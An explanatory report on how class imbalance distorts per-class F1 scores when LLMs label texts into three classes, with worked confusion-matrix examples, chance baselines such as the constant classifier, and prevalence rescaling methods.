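# Why per-class F1 scores can mislead in three-way LLM classification with one dominant label

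## Three-way classification, the confusion matrix and the F1 score

Three-way text classification sorts each text into exactly one of three classes. Researchers now often use a large language model (LLM) for this, giving it a description of the classes and a text to label. To evaluate the model, they compare its labels with human labels for the same texts and usually publish an F1 score for each class. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the class's texts that the model found with the share of the texts it assigned to the class that belong there. When one class makes up most of the data, a high score for one class and a low score for another often don't show that the model has learned the first and failed to learn the second, because of how F1 is calculated.

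### The three labels and why one dominates

Stance detection, a typical case, classifies texts by whether the writer supports a target, opposes it, or does neither. If the target is a ban on cars in a city centre, "My kids can finally cycle to school" counts as support, "This will finish off every shop on the high street" counts as opposition, and "The council votes on Thursday" is neutral. Sentiment analysis similarly uses the labels positive, negative and neutral.

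In automated fact-checking, a system compares a claim with evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to decide. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese benchmark that includes the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. This claim is labelled "refuted" because a source states that the service is free.

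The third class in these tasks is a catch-all. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines neutral to include texts with no discernible stance, texts unrelated to the target, plain information, and anything ambiguous. A lot of ordinary writing fits that description, so neutral is often the biggest class by a wide margin. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) reports class shares for several collections of news articles, where the task is to judge an article's sentiment towards a person or organisation. In SentiCoref, a Slovenian collection, 75.1% of the test items are neutral, 12.9% negative and 12.0% positive. In the Slovenian part of another collection, AspectBench, neutral makes up 82.6% and negative only 1.2%.

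Neutral can be the dominant label even in texts that ought to be full of opinions. The sentiment test in *ltzGLUE* (2026), a set of language-understanding tests for Luxembourgish, uses sentences from a news site's commentary and readers' letters. Of its 926 sentences, 679 are neutral and only 54 are positive.

The imbalance can also come from how researchers assemble a test set. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merges two older datasets into a test of scientific claims. One of the two had no contradicted claims, so "contradict" makes up only 7.5% of the merged set, against 42.2% for "support" and 50.4% for "not enough evidence". These shares are therefore very weak evidence of how often scientific claims are wrong.

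The remainder class is not always the largest. Niwa and colleagues took their claims from LLM answers, which were more often right than wrong, and 48.6% of the claims were labelled as supported, 29.2% as lacking enough information and 13.1% as refuted. The rest were opinions and other statements that could not be called true or false. Some collections have no dominant class. In NewsMTSC, a set of English political news that Chatterjee and colleagues also use, 39.7% of the labels are neutral and 37.4% are negative.

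An item's *reference label* is the label, usually from human annotators, that an evaluator checks the prediction against. The *prevalence* (p) of a class is the share of test items that have it as their reference label, and the *dominant label* is the class with by far the highest prevalence. Human reference labels can be unreliable. The two native speakers who labelled the Luxembourgish sentences reached only 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, before they resolved their disagreements.

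F1 scores tend to be high for common labels. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models did far better on the dominant labels of several benchmarks than on the rare ones, and that most had an F1 below 0.20 on a rare label for conflicting evidence. Those models may be unable to recognise conflicting evidence, but the F1 scores alone can't establish that.

### Labels without probabilities

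Older classifiers usually gave evaluators scores as well as labels. In the set-up that Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) describe in *A Review of the F-Measure*, a classifier puts an item into the class if the item's score exceeds some threshold. An evaluator can move the threshold to see how the classifier behaves when it assigns a label more or less freely. The scores also give some idea of which items are likely to be misclassified. For example, Chatterjee and colleagues had probabilities from a smaller language model that they had trained on labelled examples. On SentiCoref, the model was wrong on 20.05% of all items, but on 41.67% of the tenth it was least confident about.

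A prompted LLM often returns a label without probabilities. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one model filled in a single field with its answer, and another, GPT-5.6, received up to 100 texts per request with the instruction to classify each one independently. A specialised decision model called Jev did return probabilities, but the researchers used only the label it chose. Such a test produces a list of pairs, each with a reference label and a predicted label, and every score discussed below is calculated from counts of these pairs.

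### The confusion matrix

The table of these counts is the *confusion matrix*. Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 posts about the car ban, of which 800 are neutral, 100 support it and 100 oppose it, and that a classifier sorts them like this:

| Reference label | Predicted neutral | Predicted support | Predicted oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 560 | 120 | 120 | 800 |
| Support | 15 | 70 | 15 | 100 |
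| Oppose | 15 | 15 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 590 | 205 | 205 | 1,000 |

Each row counts the posts with one reference label, and each column counts the posts to which the classifier gave one label. The correct answers are on the diagonal (560, 70 and 70). The row totals, divided by 1,000, give the prevalences, which are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The column totals, likewise divided, give each label's *prediction rate* (q), the share of test items to which the classifier gave that label. These rates are 0.59 for neutral and 0.205 for each of the others, so the classifier assigns "support" about twice as often as it occurs.

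Some papers swap the rows and columns of the confusion matrix. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions in the rows, and also uses "bias" for what this report calls the prediction rate. An LLM sometimes gives no usable answer. Li and colleagues count a failed response as a miss for the text's true class, so the item appears in a row total but in none of the three label columns.

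### Precision, recall and F1

*Recall* is the share of a class's items that got the right label. One divides the correct count by the row total:

- neutral: 560 / 800 = 0.70
- support: 70 / 100 = 0.70
- oppose: 70 / 100 = 0.70

*Precision* is the share of the items with a given predicted label that really belong to that class. This time one divides by the column total:

- neutral: 560 / 590 = 0.949
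- support: 70 / 205 = 0.341
- oppose: 70 / 205 = 0.341

The support column holds 135 posts that don't belong in it, and 120 of those are neutral.

*Per-class F1* is the harmonic mean of one class's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 2 × 0.949 × 0.70 / 1.649 = 0.806 for neutral and 2 × 0.341 × 0.70 / 1.041 = 0.459 for both support and oppose.

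There is a second way to write the same score, which makes its behaviour much easier to see. Write "correct" for the diagonal count of a class, "predicted" for its column total and "actual" for its row total. Then 1/precision is predicted / correct, and 1/recall is actual / correct. The two fractions add up to (predicted + actual) / correct, and dividing 2 by that gives

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

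| Class | Correct | Predicted | Actual | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 560 | 590 | 800 | 0.949 | 0.70 | 1,120 / 1,390 = 0.806 |
| Support | 70 | 205 | 100 | 0.341 | 0.70 | 140 / 305 = 0.459 |
| Oppose | 70 | 205 | 100 | 0.341 | 0.70 | 140 / 305 = 0.459 |

The standard reason for combining precision and recall with a harmonic mean is that an ordinary average is too easy to exploit (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009, *Evaluation in information retrieval*). A search engine that returns every document in its collection has a recall of 1, so its ordinary average is at least 0.5, however useless the results are. If only one document in 10,000 is relevant, its harmonic mean is 0.0002. The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller of the two values. For the support label, the ordinary average of 0.341 and 0.70 would be 0.52, while F1 is 0.46.

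Christen and colleagues find this justification weak. Other means also penalize a large gap between precision and recall (the geometric mean would give 0.49 here), and the choice among them looks arbitrary. They also note that precision and recall each estimate a probability, while F1 isn't the probability of anything. F1 can also hide large differences between classifiers. In one of their examples, a classifier with precision 0.942 and recall 0.650 has an F1 of 0.769, as does one with precision 0.654 and recall 0.933. The first misses about a third of the class but is nearly always right when it assigns the label. The second finds almost all of the class, but about a third of the labels it assigns are wrong.

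The count form also shows that the F1 for support depends only on 70, 205 and 100. The other 765 posts are not support by either reference label or prediction, so changing their predictions between neutral and oppose would not affect the score. If the classifier correctly labelled the 120 neutral posts it now labels "oppose", that would be a big improvement, but the F1 for support would still be 0.459. The score would also stay the same if the classifier labelled all 560 of its correct neutral posts "oppose" instead.

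Li and colleagues used two stance datasets, one of which consists of Chinese conversations. On that dataset, Jev and GPT-5.6 have almost the same F1 for neutral, 0.590 and 0.587, but Jev confused favour with opposition 373 times and GPT-5.6 only 35 times. Errors between those two classes don't affect the neutral score. They lower the F1 scores for favour and opposition, and GPT-5.6 is ahead by more than 0.22 on both.

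### Where the measure comes from

F1 ignores most of the table, which makes more sense in information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the score originated. *Evaluation*, a chapter of Van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979) that draws on a 1974 paper, compares the set of documents relevant to a query with the set the system retrieved. The chapter's measure, E, is the number of documents that are in only one of the sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. A perfect search has an E of 0, and F1 is 1 − E. For the support class, the classifier missed 30 posts and wrongly included 135, so E is (30 + 135) / (205 + 100) = 0.541 and F1 is 0.459, matching the earlier result.

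The measure got its name later, which Christen and colleagues trace to the Fourth Message Understanding Conference in 1992, where systems that extract facts from text were evaluated. By one later account, the name was an accident, because someone there mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for the measure.

Search needed a measure like this because accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when the class of interest is rare. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze note that normally over 99.9% of the documents in a collection are irrelevant to a given query. A system that returns nothing is then more than 99.9% accurate. The car-ban posts have a milder version of the problem. The classifier labels 700 of 1,000 posts correctly, while a program that always answered "neutral" would get 800 right. Precision and recall avoid this problem by ignoring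 the irrelevant documents that the system correctly left out, since the number of those doesn't matter to people who run searches.

Van Rijsbergen's chapter also quotes Swets, who in 1967 wanted a measure of how well a system distinguishes wanted from unwanted items, regardless of how readily it returns items. F1 does not meet that requirement. Van Rijsbergen built E around a user who trades precision against recall, with a parameter for how much more the user cares about recall, and F1 is the version in which the user cares about both equally.

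F1 suits a search engine, where the relevant documents are the only class of interest. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that it suits only problems of this kind, and Christen and colleagues agree that it fits only when the remaining items don't matter at all. A researcher who studies opinion on the car ban cares about all three groups, so three-way classification falls well outside those conditions. Per-class F1 treats each class in turn as the "relevant documents" and merges the other two into a background, yet the three scores are then reported side by side as if they were comparable.

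A model can find two classes about equally well and still get very different F1 scores for them. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), a language model called GaMS judged the sentiment of 371 mentions in old newspapers, 287 of them neutral and 44 negative. It recognised 75.0% of the negative mentions and 73.9% of the neutral ones, but its F1 was 0.478 for negative and 0.794 for neutral. It is hard to say how much of any such gap comes from skill, because models differ from class to class in several ways at once (GaMS found only 30.0% of the positive mentions).

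The car-ban classifier recognises all three classes equally well. It labels 70% of the posts in each class correctly and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Yet its F1 is 0.806 for neutral posts and 0.459 for each of the other two classes, a gap of 0.35.

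## The F1 a classifier gets without reading the text

Part of that gap would exist even if the classifier ignored the text. A program that assigns the three labels at random will still get some posts right, and it will score a higher F1 on neutral than on support because there are eight times as many neutral posts. Its expected F1 for a class depends only on the prevalence of the class and the share of posts that get the label.

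### Guessing at random

Suppose that a class has prevalence p in a test set of N items, and that a guesser picks a share q of the items at random and gives them the label. The counts in the F1 formula are then easy to work out:

- actual: pN items belong to the class
- predicted: qN items get the label
- correct: a share p of any random selection belongs to the class, so pqN labels are right on average

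This gives

F1 = 2pqN / (qN + pN) = 2pq / (p + q)

The guesser's precision on a label is the label's prevalence, p, however often it guesses that label. Its recall is q, the share of all posts to which it gives the label. Its F1 is therefore the harmonic mean of p and q, regardless of the size of the test set. For the neutral label in the car ban posts, p is 0.8. A guesser that answers "neutral" for a fifth of all posts has an expected F1 of 0.32. If it answers "neutral" for four fifths of them, its expected F1 rises to 0.80, even though it still ignores the text.

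The formula is exact if the guesser assigns the class to a fixed number of randomly chosen items. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives it for this case, in which the number of correct labels follows a hypergeometric distribution. If the guesser instead tosses a weighted coin for each item, the number of items assigned to the class varies slightly between runs, and the formula is a close approximation for large test sets.

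One common baseline guesses each class in proportion to its prevalence, so q = p and F1 = 2p² / 2p = p. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) derive this result for three classes with shares a, b and c. The guesser's precision and recall for the first class are both a, so its F1 is also a. They also simulated 1,000 rounds of such guessing for each of their datasets, and the average scores were very close to the calculated ones.

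A uniform guesser assigns each of the three labels a third of the time, so q = 1/3 and the formula becomes 2p / (3p + 1). This is at most 0.5, even for a class that makes up all of the data. On a rare class, uniform guessing gives a higher F1 than proportional guessing (0.154 against 0.100 when p is 0.1) because it assigns the rare label more often.

The *constant classifier* gives every item the same label. Here q = 1, so recall is 1, precision is p, and

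F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On a dominant label this is a very high score:

| Prevalence of the dominant label | F1 of the constant classifier | F1 when guessing in proportion | F1 when guessing uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.429 |
| 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.471 |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.95 | 0.494 |

In SentiCoref, the Slovenian news collection in which 75.1% of the test items are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" would get an F1 of 0.858 for that class. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of LLMs that sort German survey answers into categories, warns that F1 can mislead even if a model merely tends towards the most common category.

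### Why labelling everything is the best blind strategy

The constant classifier has the highest F1 in every row of the table, and this is no accident. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 for a class by giving that label to everything, however rare the class is. The proof is short:

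1. To a classifier with no information, all items look equally likely to belong to the class. It doesn't matter which ones it labels, only how many. Call this number c.
2. Each labelled item belongs to the class with probability p, so the expected number of correct labels is cp.
3. The number of items in the class, a, doesn't depend on the classifier. Once c is chosen, the denominator of F1 is therefore a + c, and the expected F1 is 2cp / (a + c).
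4. This fraction grows with every additional label, so the best choice is to label all the items.

Lipton and colleagues show the last step with a derivative, but it also follows without calculus. Each extra label adds 2p to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, which moves the score towards 2p. Because c / (a + c) is less than 1, the score is always below 2p, so each extra label raises it. For the support posts, with a = 100 and p = 0.1, labelling 100 posts at random gives an F1 of 0.10, labelling 500 gives 0.167, and labelling all 1,000 gives 0.182.

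A blind strategy that varies the number of labels at random can't have an expected F1 above 2p / (1 + p), because its expected score is an average of scores that are each at most that high. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, which covers almost any measure and every two-way classifier that ignores its input. They assume that the test items are in random order, since a fixed list of answers might otherwise happen to match the reference labels. They leave classification into three or more classes open, but this doesn't matter for the F1 of a single class, which depends only on which items get that label and which don't.

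The same reasoning explains another result in the paper by Lipton and colleagues. Suppose a classifier gives each post a calibrated probability of being support, meaning that 30% of the posts with a probability of 0.3 really are support. The researcher has to choose a threshold above which a post gets the label. Labelling one more post with probability s adds 2s to the top of the F1 fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, credit the first proof to Zhao and colleagues (2013).

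If the best F1 for support is 0.46, for example, the researcher should label a post as support whenever its probability of being support is above 0.23, although a post at that threshold is more than three times as likely to be something else. The threshold can never exceed 0.5, because F1 can't exceed 1. The theorem about labelling everything is the special case in which the researcher has no information about individual posts. Every post then has a support probability of 0.1, and the best F1 is 0.182. Half of that is 0.091, so every post is above the threshold.

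Lipton and colleagues point out that whether a text should get a label therefore depends on the other texts in the test set. A text with a probability of 0.1 should get the label if it is the most likely one in its batch. In a large batch where every other text has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same text should not get the label.

Lipton and colleagues also ran into the problem in practice when they assigned index terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They set the thresholds to maximise the unweighted mean of the terms' F1 scores. For some very rare terms the classifier had almost no useful information, and it assigned several of them, including "platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "platypus" was below 0.0005, and its threshold was half that value. Assigning the term so widely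 was the right way to maximise the mean F1, though nobody looking for articles about platypuses would want it.

In that task a document can have many terms, so the classifier can decide about each one separately. A three-way classifier has to choose one label for each post, so any post it adds to support must come out of neutral or oppose, and it can't follow the threshold rule for all three classes at once. A prompted LLM that returns only labels has no threshold to move. The rule still matters when researchers compare such an LLM with a trained classifier, because someone may have tuned the classifier's threshold for F1. The classifier could then score higher by assigning a label more often, without being better at recognising the class.

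### Two baselines for the car-ban classifier

The car-ban classifier answers "neutral" for 590 posts and gives each of the other labels to 205. The *same-rate guesser* uses the labels exactly as often but assigns them at random. One can build it by taking the classifier's own 1,000 answers and shuffling them among the posts. On average, this produces the following confusion matrix:

| Reference label | Predicted neutral | Predicted support | Predicted oppose | Total |
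|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 472 | 164 | 164 | 800 |
| Support | 59 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 100 |
| Oppose | 59 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 100 |
| Total | 590 | 205 | 205 | 1,000 |

The F1 for neutral is 2 × 472 / (590 + 800) = 0.679, and for support it is 2 × 20.5 / (205 + 100) = 0.134. Here are the classifier's scores next to those of the various baselines (oppose has the same values as support):

| | Neutral | Support |
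|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesser | 0.471 | 0.154 |
| Same-rate guesser | 0.679 | 0.134 |
| Guesser in proportion to prevalence | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Constant classifier for that label | 0.889 | 0.182 |
| The car-ban classifier | 0.806 | 0.459 |

On its own, an F1 of 0.806 on a class with prevalence 0.8 doesn't show that a model used the text. Always answering "neutral" would score higher, and answering "neutral" at random 81% of the time would score the same. An F1 of 0.459 for support is stronger evidence of skill, even though it is lower, because no strategy that ignores the text can expect more than 0.182.

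The same-rate guesser is the right baseline for testing whether the labels carry any information about the class. Its prediction rates and the class prevalences are the same as the model's, so only the match between labels and posts can explain a difference in scores. The car-ban classifier passes this test on both classes. It labels 560 neutral posts correctly, while shuffling its labels gives 472 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. It labels 70 support posts correctly, while shuffling gives 20.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Neither result could plausibly be luck. Passing the test doesn't show that a model understands stance, because it might be relying on a crude cue such as post length.

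A guesser that assigns labels in proportion to their prevalence is a poor substitute here, because it answers "neutral" 800 times and the classifier only 590 times. Comparing their F1 scores mixes up how often each one uses the label with how well it places it. The guesser's F1 for neutral is 0.800, which makes the classifier's 0.806 look like almost no skill. Powers (2015), in *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study*, argues more generally that recall, precision and F1 mean little without either the prevalence and the prediction rate or the score expected from chance.

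The constant classifier is the baseline for the more practical question of whether the model beats the cheapest alternative. A program that always answers "neutral" costs nothing to build or run, so someone who cares only about the F1 for neutral has no reason to pay for an LLM that scores 0.806. Flach and Kull argue for this baseline because a random guesser's F1 keeps rising as it uses the label more, so the guesser to beat is the one that always uses it. This baseline is also easier to calculate from a published table, because it requires only the label's prevalence.

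However, few people care only about the F1 for neutral. The program that scores 0.889 on neutral finds no supporters or opponents of the car ban, and its F1 for both of those classes is 0. The 0.182 for support belongs to a different program, one that answers "support" to everything. No blind program can have both scores at once, so a model that falls slightly short of several constant baselines may still be far more useful than any of the constants. (Averages over the classes behave differently. As Opitz shows, macro F1, the plain mean of the per-class scores, can't exceed 1/3 by chance in a three-way task.)

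### Scoring below the constant

The car-ban classifier's F1 on neutral is 0.083 lower than the constant's. Van de Bijl and colleagues would treat this as "a major warning sign". They regard beating the best blind guesser as a minimum requirement for any new model, and say that failing to do so calls into question how much the model has learned from the data. When they tested five standard algorithms on predicting heart disease, two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, had lower F-scores than this baseline. They conclude that these two methods should be reconsidered. They concede that the algorithms were not tuned for F-score, while the baseline is by construction the best blind guesser for it, but they think the comparison is fair because the requirement is so modest.

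When one class dominates, a classifier that gives every post that label gets a high F1 for the class. If 80% of posts are neutral, labeling every post neutral gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.889 for neutral. Flach and Kull note that any model whose precision or recall is below the prevalence of the class has a lower F1 than this constant classifier. A model therefore has to find more than 80% of the neutral posts to beat it, even with perfect precision. Suppose a model labels 600 of 800 neutral posts correctly and never mistakes a supporter or an opponent for neutral. Its F1 for neutral is 1,200 / 1,400 = 0.857, which is still below 0.889.

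The requirement is also much harder to meet on some classes than on others. Suppose a classifier, like the one in the example, has the same recall on every class and splits its errors evenly. It needs a recall of about 0.38 to match the constant on support, barely above the 0.33 it would get by guessing uniformly, but about 0.82 to match it on neutral. If its recall is between 0.38 and 0.82, it beats the constant on the rare classes and loses to it on the dominant one, although it recognises all three equally well.

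So a score below the constant shows that the model is a bad way to maximise that F1, but not that it has learned nothing. The heart-disease results are also weak evidence that the model learned nothing because the test set was only a tenth of a 303-patient dataset. Scores close to those of the same-rate guesser on all three classes would be better evidence.

Treating the constant as a test of learning can also lead developers to make the wrong changes. Powers describes how developers of language-processing systems raised their F-scores by making the systems guess. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb otherwise, and some systems tagged it as a noun everywhere, which gives an F1 of 0.947 for nouns. Suppose another system tries to tell the two uses apart and gets 80% of each right. In 1,000 sentences, it would find 80 of the 100 verbs, compared with none for the first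 system, but its F1 for nouns would be lower, at 0.878.

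## How the mix of classes changes precision and F1

A classifier that does read the text also scores differently on different mixes of classes. Suppose the researcher adds another 1,000 neutral posts to the 1,000 posts about the car ban. The classifier still finds 70 of the 100 supporters, so its recall for support stays at 0.70. But it labels 15% of neutral posts as support, so the new posts add 150 false positives. Precision for support falls from 70 / 205 = 0.341 to 70 / 355 = 0.197, and F1 falls from 0.459 to 0.308, although the classifier treats each kind of post as before.

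### Precision and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a label given a class (recall) into the probability of a class given a label (precision). For the support label it gives

precision = p(support) × recall / q(support)

The denominator is the prediction rate, and all three classes contribute to it. It is the sum of

- p(support) × the share of support posts labelled support (the recall)
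- p(neutral) × the share of neutral posts labelled support
- p(oppose) × the share of oppose posts labelled support

For the original 1,000 posts, the denominator is 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.015 = 0.205, so precision is 0.07 / 0.205 = 0.341, as before. Recall is calculated within a single row of the confusion matrix, so it doesn't depend on how many posts each class has, provided that the kind of posts within each class stays the same.

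The shares of the other two classes can change precision for support even if the share of support stays the same. The car-ban classifier doesn't show this effect because it mislabels neutral and oppose posts as support at the same rate. Suppose a different classifier also has a recall of 0.70 for support, but gives that label to 5% of neutral posts and 25% of oppose posts. With 80% neutral, 10% support and 10% oppose, its precision for support is 0.519. If neutral falls to 45% and oppose rises to 45%, while support stays at 10%, its precision drops to 0.341.

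Hate speech detection has this problem. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had people label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country. Detection models confuse the two. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country scored as most hateful, an average of 32.3% were offensive rather than hateful, and this share tended to be higher where the ratio of offensive to hateful tweets was higher.

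Results from LLMs also suggest that precision depends more on the mix of classes than recall does. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), language models classified texts by their writers' personality traits. The two classes of a trait had nearly equal precision when they were equally common, but a gap appeared when one was more common. The gap in recall varied a lot from model to model, even on balanced data.

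### One classifier on three mixes

Here are the scores of the car-ban classifier on three mixes, with its recalls and error pattern held fixed (oppose again has the same values as support):

| Neutral / support / oppose | Neutral precision | Neutral F1 | Support precision | Support F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.949 | 0.806 | 0.341 | 0.459 |
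| 95% / 2.5% / 2.5% | 0.989 | 0.820 | 0.107 | 0.185 |

When the classes are equal in size, the F1 scores are the same, so the whole gap of 0.35 in the running example comes from the mix. At 95% neutral, the gap grows to 0.63. The classifier still finds 70% of the supporters at that mix, but its F1 for support is 0.185, which looks like failure. A program that answers "support" to everything would get about the same F1 on the 80/10/10 mix.

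The neutral F1 score barely changes between the last two rows because it is already close to its maximum. With a recall of 0.70, F1 cannot exceed 0.824 even if precision is perfect. The support F1 score approaches zero as supporters become rarer.

Precision is also most sensitive to prevalence when a class is rare. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (Balayla, 2021) gives the prevalence at which the curve of precision against prevalence bends most sharply. If r is the recall and f is the share of other items that wrongly get the label, the bend is at √f / (√r + √f). For support, with r = 0.70 and f = 0.15, that is a prevalence of about 32%. The slope there is 1, so a drop of one percentage point in prevalence lowers precision by about one point. At a prevalence of 10%, the same drop lowers precision by about 2.5 points, and at 2.5%, by almost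 4. For neutral, at 80%, it lowers precision by only 0.3 points.

A better classifier has the same problem at lower prevalences. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a two-class example with a recall of 0.80 on the class of interest and 0.90 on the other. When the prevalence of the class of interest drops from 50% to 0.1%, precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016.

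### Rescaling the confusion matrix

A reader who has the full confusion matrix can calculate what the scores would be with a different mix of classes. The method, which Opitz calls prevalence scaling, is to multiply all the counts for a class (a row in the layout used here) by the same number. This changes the size of the class but preserves the proportions of its correct answers and errors.

Prevalence calibration is the special case in which every class ends up the same size. The multiplier for each class is the total number of items, divided by the number of classes times the size of the class. For neutral this is 1,000 / (3 × 800) = 0.417, and for each of the others it is 1,000 / (3 × 100) = 3.33. The calibrated matrix is

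| Reference label | Predicted neutral | Predicted support | Predicted oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 233.3 | 50 | 50 | 333.3 |
| Support | 50 | 233.3 | 50 | 333.3 |
| Oppose | 50 | 50 | 233.3 | 333.3 |
| Total | 333.3 | 333.3 | 333.3 | 1,000 |

Every F1 is now 2 × 233.3 / (333.3 + 333.3) = 0.70.

Calibration can also change how systems rank. Opitz recalculated the results of a 2017 contest in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two official winners ranked fourth among the eight leading systems on macro F1, with 65.4 out of 100. After calibration, it scored 67.7 and tied for first with the other winner.

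Assuming equal classes is still an assumption about the mix, and often an unrealistic one. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) lets the user choose any reference prevalence, and warns that the choice can affect which classifier looks best. Suppose a cautious classifier finds 50% of supporters and wrongly labels 2% of other posts as support, while an eager one finds 80% and wrongly labels 10%. If half of the posts are support, the eager classifier has the higher F1, at 0.842 against 0.658. If only 5% are support, the cautious one does, at 0.532 against 0.432. Calibrating to equal classes would therefore pick the wrong classifier for someone who wants the highest F1 on posts that are mostly neutral.

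### Estimating precision on new texts

Often a researcher has old test results and a new, unlabelled collection. Opitz points out that the old recalls are enough to estimate precision on the new texts, in three steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence of the class in the new collection, for example from a survey or a small labelled sample.
2. Run the classifier on the new texts and count how often it gives the label. This is the new prediction rate.
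3. Multiply the old recall by the estimated prevalence and divide by the prediction rate.

Suppose the researcher expects 4% of the new posts to support the car ban, and the classifier labels 17.2% of them as support. The estimated precision is 0.70 × 0.04 / 0.172 = 0.163, and the estimated F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.04 / (0.172 + 0.04) = 0.264. If the old report contains the full confusion matrix, the researcher can skip the second step, because the rows show how often the classifier gives the label to each class.

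The old precision of 0.341 can't be reused here, because it would imply a recall of 0.341 × 0.172 / 0.04 = 1.47, meaning that the classifier found 147% of the supporters.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the size of this mistake on financial data. Their detector looks for sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures and treats them as signs of an official economic announcement. Because official records show when announcements really happened, they could check every detection. They ran the detector on three sets of dates:

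| Dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 0.183 |

Averaging the first two precisions gives an estimate of 0.955 for the third set, more than five times the true value. Bayes' rule gives 0.177, but that calculation used the detector's recall on the third set, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. With the recall of 0.90 from the Federal Reserve dates, the rule would have given about 0.23, which is still much closer to the true value than 0.955.

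Huang and colleagues explain that when almost every item in a test set belongs to a class, the test reveals little about false alarms for that class, because few items could produce one. The same is true of a dominant label. On the 95% mix, random guessing would get a precision of 0.95 for neutral, so a precision of 0.989 is less impressive than it looks.

Precision can stay fairly high even when a class is rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a spam filter on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, then calculated its precision for lower shares of spam. At 5% spam, precision was still 86.36%, so about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate. Working backwards from that figure gives a precision of about 99% on the balanced test. Precision stays this high because the filter very rarely flags a legitimate message, which matters more for a rare class than a few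 extra points of recall.

### Comparing scores from different test sets

F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not comparable unless one adjusts for the mix. Three of the news collections described earlier have very different shares of negative items. A classifier with the car-ban classifier's recalls and error pattern would get these scores on them:

| Collection | Neutral share | Negative share | Neutral F1 | Negative F1 |
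|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsMTSC (English) | 39.7% | 37.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| SentiCoref (Slovenian) | 75.1% | 12.9% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| AspectBench (Slovenian part) | 82.6% | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The classifier does not understand English much better than Slovenian, and it can recognise negative coverage in AspectBench, though the last column alone might suggest otherwise. Baygin and colleagues likewise say that differences in such scores can't by themselves be attributed to differences between models.

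Class-balanced test sets are a common source of the problem. Researchers have good reason to build them, since a random sample of 300 posts from the 95% mix would contain only seven or eight supporters. But a balanced test overstates the F1 a rare class will get when the classifier is used on a skewed collection. The car-ban classifier would score 0.70 for support on the balanced test and 0.185 in use. The balanced test would also understate its F1 for neutral, which would be 0.70 on the test and 0.820 in use. If the researcher knows the real class shares, prevalence scaling corrects both errors.

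*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured such differences on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers tested neural networks on balanced data, then on data where the largest class was up to ten times as big as the smallest. F1 changed by as much as 0.46 on a single task. They made the skewed sets by subsampling the same collections, so the images within each class should have stayed similar. The change in class mix is therefore the obvious explanation.

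### When the test mix matches the real one

Precision's dependence on prevalence can also be useful. Suppose a campaign group wants to write to everyone who has posted in favour of the car ban, and uses the classifier to find them. If 95% of posts are neutral, only about one in nine people on its list would be supporters. The group needs to know this, but can't work it out from the recall of 0.70. Users who have only the labels can judge how far to trust them from the precision measured on the same mix of classes as their own data.

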